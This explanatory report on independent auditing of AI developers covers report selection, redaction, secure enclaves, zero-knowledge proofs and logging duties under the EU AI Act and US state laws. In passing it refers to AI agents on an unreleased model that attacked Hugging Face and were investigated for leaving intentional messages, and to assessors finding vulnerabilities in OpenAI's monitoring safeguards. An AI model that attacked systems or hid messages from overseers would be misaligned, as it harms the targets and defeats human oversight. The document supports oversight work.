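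A developer that hires its own auditors can mislead the public even when the auditors are honest, because it can choose which report to publish. Suppose each of three competent auditors has a 30% chance of missing a particular fault, and their errors are independent. If the developer hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that it can publish one that misses the fault is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent developers from selecting reports this way. They also call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the company. Requiring developers to announce each audit before it starts would also help, because outsiders could then notice if a report was never published.

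Who controls an audit's scope can matter more than who pays for it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's limits on dates and topics kept the investigators from asking how training had produced the behaviour. Readers could come away with an incomplete picture even if everything the investigators wrote about the permitted questions was true. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge.

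Redaction is reasonable when it protects customers or prevents an attacker from learning about a weakness. The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry allowed much broader redaction. Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others, and readers can't check whether those paraphrases are fair.

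OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. Critics objected that a report produced on these terms couldn't be called independent, particularly since OpenAI would decide whether to invite the same people to investigate the next incident.

Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged much of this in the report. They wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They said this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their claims and conclusions. They also credited OpenAI with supplying more data when they pointed out gaps.

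The two accounts largely agree on the facts, and the published findings were unflattering to OpenAI. The worry about dependence is still justified, because it applies most to things a reader can't see, such as a softened sentence or a question nobody asked. METR says it changed no conclusions in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because of OpenAI's review. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

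The test of OpenAI's monitoring had worse terms in one respect, because the assessors couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. If readers don't know whether anything was removed, they can't tell a summary that omits a serious finding from a summary of an audit that never made that finding. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations.

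For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public risk report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on such evidence, which requires no extra work from developers and shows readers which conclusions they can't check for themselves.

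### Who can force a fix

None of these assessors can make a developer fix anything. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its live safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Audit contracts should include a follow-up visit to repeat the same attacks, which would presumably take much less time than finding them did.

Under the November agreements, a disagreement goes first to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and executives, who have a fixed time to resolve it. If they can't, it goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee receives unredacted reports and can speak to assessors in private. This is better than leaving the decision to the managers whose work is under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

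Outside pressure has to come from publication, customers, insurers, courts or regulators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when buying AI systems, and rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises company accountants. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients. Courts may also act, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

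### Working on site

The simplest way to protect secrets is to have auditors read them in the developer's building. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as document-review rooms, accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each auditor's role requires, and a log of every file the auditor opens. They also suggest appointing one employee to co-ordinate the audit, because supervising visitors takes staff time.

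If the material is too sensitive even for that, OpenAI may have one of its researchers run the analysis on the assessor's behalf. The auditor then has to trust that the researcher ran the right analysis on the right data. Planting a few known entries first and checking that the analysis finds them would reduce the need for trust. The Hugging Face investigators used a similar arrangement for part of the message board. They worked directly with about 1.2 million entries, but examined the other 18.8 million together with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these didn't look like intentional messages.

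Another option is an interface that returns activations or probabilities but never the weights. This can still leak information about the model. A language model's last step multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 words. The resulting lists of scores can vary in only d independent directions, however many replies an auditor collects. Anyone with enough complete lists can count those directions to find d, which is part of the model's design. Developers can limit this by rounding the scores or returning only a few of them, but the auditor then gets less precise evidence.

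### Secure enclaves and attestation

Sometimes the developer wants to keep its model's weights private, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions private so that the developer can't train on them. They can still run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner and operating system can't normally read.

1. Both sides inspect the test program and agree on it. They calculate its hash, the short fingerprint that also reveals changes to a log.
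2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates the hash of what it has loaded. This is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that can be traced to its manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation. Both sides check the signature and compare the measurement with the hash from step 1.
4. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
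5. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as "37 failures in 1,000 questions". It signs this result together with the hashes of the program, the weights and the questions.

In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu and colleagues found that protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The inconvenience may matter more than the slowdown. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

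Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has found a way to break into the enclave or steal its signing key. They also have to read the program carefully, because an enclave will run a program even if it leaks the weights. The result applies only to the weights whose hash appears in it. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would have to run the public service in enclaves too and publish attestations with the same hash.

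### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer then proves that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input. The auditor can check the proof but learns nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where:

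```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |
```

The checker picks two numbers at random, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by them:

B × r = (17, 23), so A × (B × r) = (63, 143)

C × r = (63, 143)

The results match. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in the corner of C, the second result would have been (63, 145), which would have exposed the error. The check could miss a false claim if r is an unlucky choice, but this is extremely unlikely when r comes from a large enough set of numbers. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes a trillion small multiplications, while this check takes 300 million. A zero-knowledge proof applies checks of this general kind to committed numbers, with extra steps that keep the numbers hidden.

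A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 test questions would take about 250 hours on the same equipment. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading models are also much larger. Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient on large computations before anybody can rely on them at scale.

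With a cryptographic proof, the auditor has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not the chip or the developer's staff. But a proof about the committed weights doesn't show that customers are using those weights, and a proof about training data can't show that the data are accurate or complete.

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs also require someone to write the question as a program beforehand. This works for narrow, repeated claims, such as a model's score on a private test or whether two audits examined the same weights, but not for an investigation like the Hugging Face inquiry, in which nobody knew at the start exactly what to ask.

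## What laws and standards require

Developers and operators have kept most of the records described so far voluntarily, and outsiders have seen them on terms the companies agreed to. Legislators have begun to make some of this compulsory. The practical effect of such a rule depends on what records or explanations it requires, who may inspect them, how long they must be kept, and when the duty starts.

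The European Union's 2024 AI Act has detailed rules on logs. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, mainly covers what the largest developers must publish and report.

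| Rule | What must exist | Who may inspect it | How long | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (provider) | A system able to log events automatically, and the logs the provider controls | Authorities, on a reasoned request | At least six months | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 13 (provider) | Instructions on accuracy, known risks, and reading the outputs and logs | Deployers and authorities | Ten years, with the technical documentation | Same dates |
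| AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Authorities, through the technical documentation | Ten years for the documentation | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployer) | The logs the deployer controls, and notice to people the system affects | Authorities, for the logs | At least six months for the logs | Same dates |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, plus evaluations and incident reports for the riskiest models | The European Commission | Ten years for documentation under the Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
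| California SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and incident reports | The public; incident reports go to a state office | Five years for the full text of redacted documents | January 2026 |

### Later dates, and systems that escape them

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force and postponed them by 16 months, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons.

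The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption that could matter more than the delay. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring system that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

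The scope of the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers often update AI systems, and replacing the underlying model can change many decisions without changing the user interface. A provider that wants to keep its exemption has an incentive to call every update minor, and nobody else can easily check this without version records.

### What "automatic recording of events" leaves open

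The central logging rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The recorded events should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

These purposes are sensible, but the article doesn't define an event for most systems. A provider could log one event per decision, or one for every document the system read and every tool it called. The article doesn't mention the input, the output, the model version or the model's written reasoning. It also doesn't require that later changes to the log be detectable, although a provider might need that protection to meet the Act's separate cybersecurity rules.

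Article 12 of the AI Act requires systems to be able to log, but the Act does not explicitly require logging to be left on. Articles 19 and 26, as they stand in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, require providers and deployers to keep the logs their system generates, "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer that switches logging off has no new logs to keep, and would probably breach its duties to follow the instructions and monitor the system only if the instructions tell it to leave logging on.

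The lawmakers were more specific about one use. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

A reviewer can check each item on this list, so lawmakers can write such a rule without prescribing software. The Act has no equivalent list for hiring, credit or education.

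*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier it is to check a definite rule. It presents a tool that looks for compliance gaps in companies' questionnaire answers. In a small test on 41 answers about nine AI systems, the tool identified every case of illegally short log retention with no false alarms, because it only had to compare a number with the six-month minimum. Its F1 score across all types of gap was lower, at 0.83.

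The same tool also checks for "mandatory" log fields, including a timestamp, an input reference, the output and an operator's identifier. The list is reasonable, but it comes from Driouich and colleagues, not Article 12. Another auditor could use a different list and reach a different verdict on the same log.

### The standards meant to fill the gap

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can use another method, but must then show that it meets the law.

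The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas. Its *General FAQ* lists logging, information for users and human oversight among them. The work fell so far behind that in October 2025 the two bodies set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target.

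ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model. Organisations are meant to use it alongside a risk management system. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to it and connects logging to the AI Act. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, now lists a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970 and a European version of it that is still a final draft.

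CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, has clauses on what an event is, storage and retention, protecting logs, and events that could reveal a hazard or a substantial modification. According to its introduction, the draft sets requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged", and another clause calls for providers to keep reassessing that choice. So the standard seems to give providers, at least in part, a procedure for choosing events rather than a fixed list. Two competent providers could follow it and end up with different logs, but an auditor could ask to see the risk analysis behind each choice, which Article 12 of the EU AI Act alone doesn't clearly require.

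In January 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of the international standard. That would leave providers less than six months to redesign their logs before the first high-risk duties start. If the standards aren't ready, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications.

### A hiring system that complies

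Suppose a supermarket chain buys a system that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 60. A software vendor built the system on another company's general-purpose model and first sold it in January 2028, so it isn't exempt. The vendor is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Before the sale, the vendor has to build in logging, write instructions, and design the system so that a recruiter can interpret, override and stop it. The instructions have to state the system's accuracy, explain how to collect and read the logs and, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. The vendor has to include all this in its technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years. For hiring systems, the Act lets the vendor assess its own compliance and doesn't require an outside audit.

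The chain then has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It has to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If the chain has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

Dana applies in March 2028, and the system logs this:

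```
2028-03-06 09:14:02  application 7731 received
2028-03-06 09:14:09  application 7731 scored: 48
2028-03-06 17:30:41  recruiter R12 confirmed batch 88 (140 applications)
2028-03-06 17:30:42  application 7731 rejected
```

The vendor has a good case that this log complies with Article 12. The system recorded the events automatically, the chain can use them to monitor how many people it rejects, and the log even identifies the recruiter. A strict regulator could object that discrimination is an obvious risk in hiring and that these events do little to reveal it. But the vendor could answer that Article 12 doesn't require a hiring log to include the application's text, the criteria or the model version.

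Dana asks why the chain rejected her. She may have lacked a food-hygiene certificate that the job required, or the model may have marked her down for two years she spent looking after a child. Either reason would leave exactly these four lines, so an investigator couldn't tell from the log which one applied. The vendor couldn't reliably find out by rescoring her application, because the model's supplier released an update in April and the log doesn't show which version produced her score of 48.

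The log is also poor evidence of human oversight. It records that R12 confirmed 140 applications at once, but not whether R12 spent the whole afternoon reading them or opened none. It also doesn't show whether R12 could have changed one result without rejecting the whole batch. Janssen argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12 without showing that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible. The chain is in this position. It could produce R12's training certificate and a screenshot of the override button, but these wouldn't show whether R12 had a realistic chance to use the button.

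Article 86 of the Act gives people like Dana a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The chain can truthfully tell her that the system scored her below 60 and a recruiter confirmed the result. If it prompts the model to explain the score now, it will get a plausible explanation generated months after the decision, possibly by a different version of the model.

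Better fields would solve most of this, but only while the log exists. If Dana complains in October, seven months later, the chain may already have deleted it. A yearly check for bias has the same problem. If the chain hires at a steady rate and keeps logs for only six months, the check will cover about half the year's decisions. Six months is a minimum, and the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could well argue that hiring needs longer. But data-protection law favors deleting the logs sooner, since they are about people the chain never employed.

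Dana can't demand the log under these articles, though data-protection law may entitle her to the personal data in it. The national authority can ask for the log. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can also request records, but only through that authority.

### General-purpose models

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand a developer's documentation, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine developers. It can request access to a model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. Outside assessors have much weaker rights because they depend on a contract with the developer.

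Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and calls for risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reports. Its transparency chapter calls for developers to keep model documentation for ten years. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Following a code doesn't create a presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard does, but developers can use a code to show that they meet their duties if the Commission has found it adequate.

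This kind of documentation describes a model and its risks, but it would not help the supermarket find out why the system gave Dana 48. The vendor has to get what it needs from the model's supplier by contract, and the Act requires them to agree in writing on information and technical access.

The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office further powers where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system built on it. The AI Office then supervises the system as well, with some exceptions, such as critical infrastructure. It can order the company to give access to the system, explain it, and retain any data needed for an investigation, though a retention order can't recover logs the company has already deleted. Its inspectors can enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses an inspection faces daily penalties.

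The Act also excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model in a test, so it is doubtful that the Act required OpenAI to keep the transcripts that investigators later read. The Code, however, calls for its signatories to manage serious risks throughout a model's life.

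### State laws and voluntary promises in the United States

SB 53 covers companies' internal use of frontier models before release. Large developers, defined by the computing power used to train their models and by annual revenue, must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, and publish and follow a safety framework.

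Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. These rules are better than the terms of the METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring, which didn't let the assessors disclose the redactions. But SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. A developer has to report how far it involved outside evaluators, but it may report that it didn't involve any.

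New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend partly on how long companies keep their logs. If a company deletes them after 30 days, the auditor will see only the last month before the audit, and the company will know in advance roughly which month that is.

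Laws that require audits also need to control who carries them out. Early versions of two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers they certified some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and let people report an auditor's misconduct. AB 1405's approach seems safer to start with, because nobody yet knows the error rates of most audit methods, and legal protection would encourage developers to look for the least demanding certifier.

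The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no regulator can use it to make a company produce a record. Such promises can still be useful if companies publish what they did, since outsiders can then compare their actions with their promises.

### Flexible wording or technical detail

The best argument for flexible wording is that the right log depends on the system. A list of fields for a face-recognition camera would be of little use for a hiring system, and one for a hiring system would omit most of what an agent does. Technology also changes faster than law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before agents that use tools and write out their reasoning were common, so a list of log fields from that year would probably have omitted both the tool calls and the reasoning.

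Verma and colleagues observe that the Act also doesn't specify techniques for explainability. They think this leaves room for conflicting interpretations, but also gives people a chance to try out methods. If a law had required companies to explain decisions with sparse autoencoders, it would now look like a mistake.

The Omnibus drops the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring AI systems after sale, so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. A small vendor with one simple product may monitor it better without a form designed for a large company.

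However, flexible wording lets a company decide what to log, and therefore what investigators will be able to find out years later. Even a company acting in good faith may log too little, because storage costs money, detailed logs create legal risk, and an engineer who wants more fields can't point to a rule that requires them. Vague rules also make logs hard to compare, so a buyer can't easily tell which vendor keeps better records.

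The Act's flexible wording has not even prevented delay. The Act left the detail to standards so that the law could stay general. The standards came late, and legislators then postponed the duties. If the Act had included a short list of logging requirements, companies could have started building adequate logs in 2024.

The law could specify what a record must establish and leave the format to standards, which are easier to revise. The rule on biometric identification already comes close to this. A similar rule for hiring could require the record to establish which version of the system scored an application, what text and criteria it used, and whether a named person had the time and authority to change the result. The vendor could choose how to store that information, but the four lines in Dana's log would no longer be enough.
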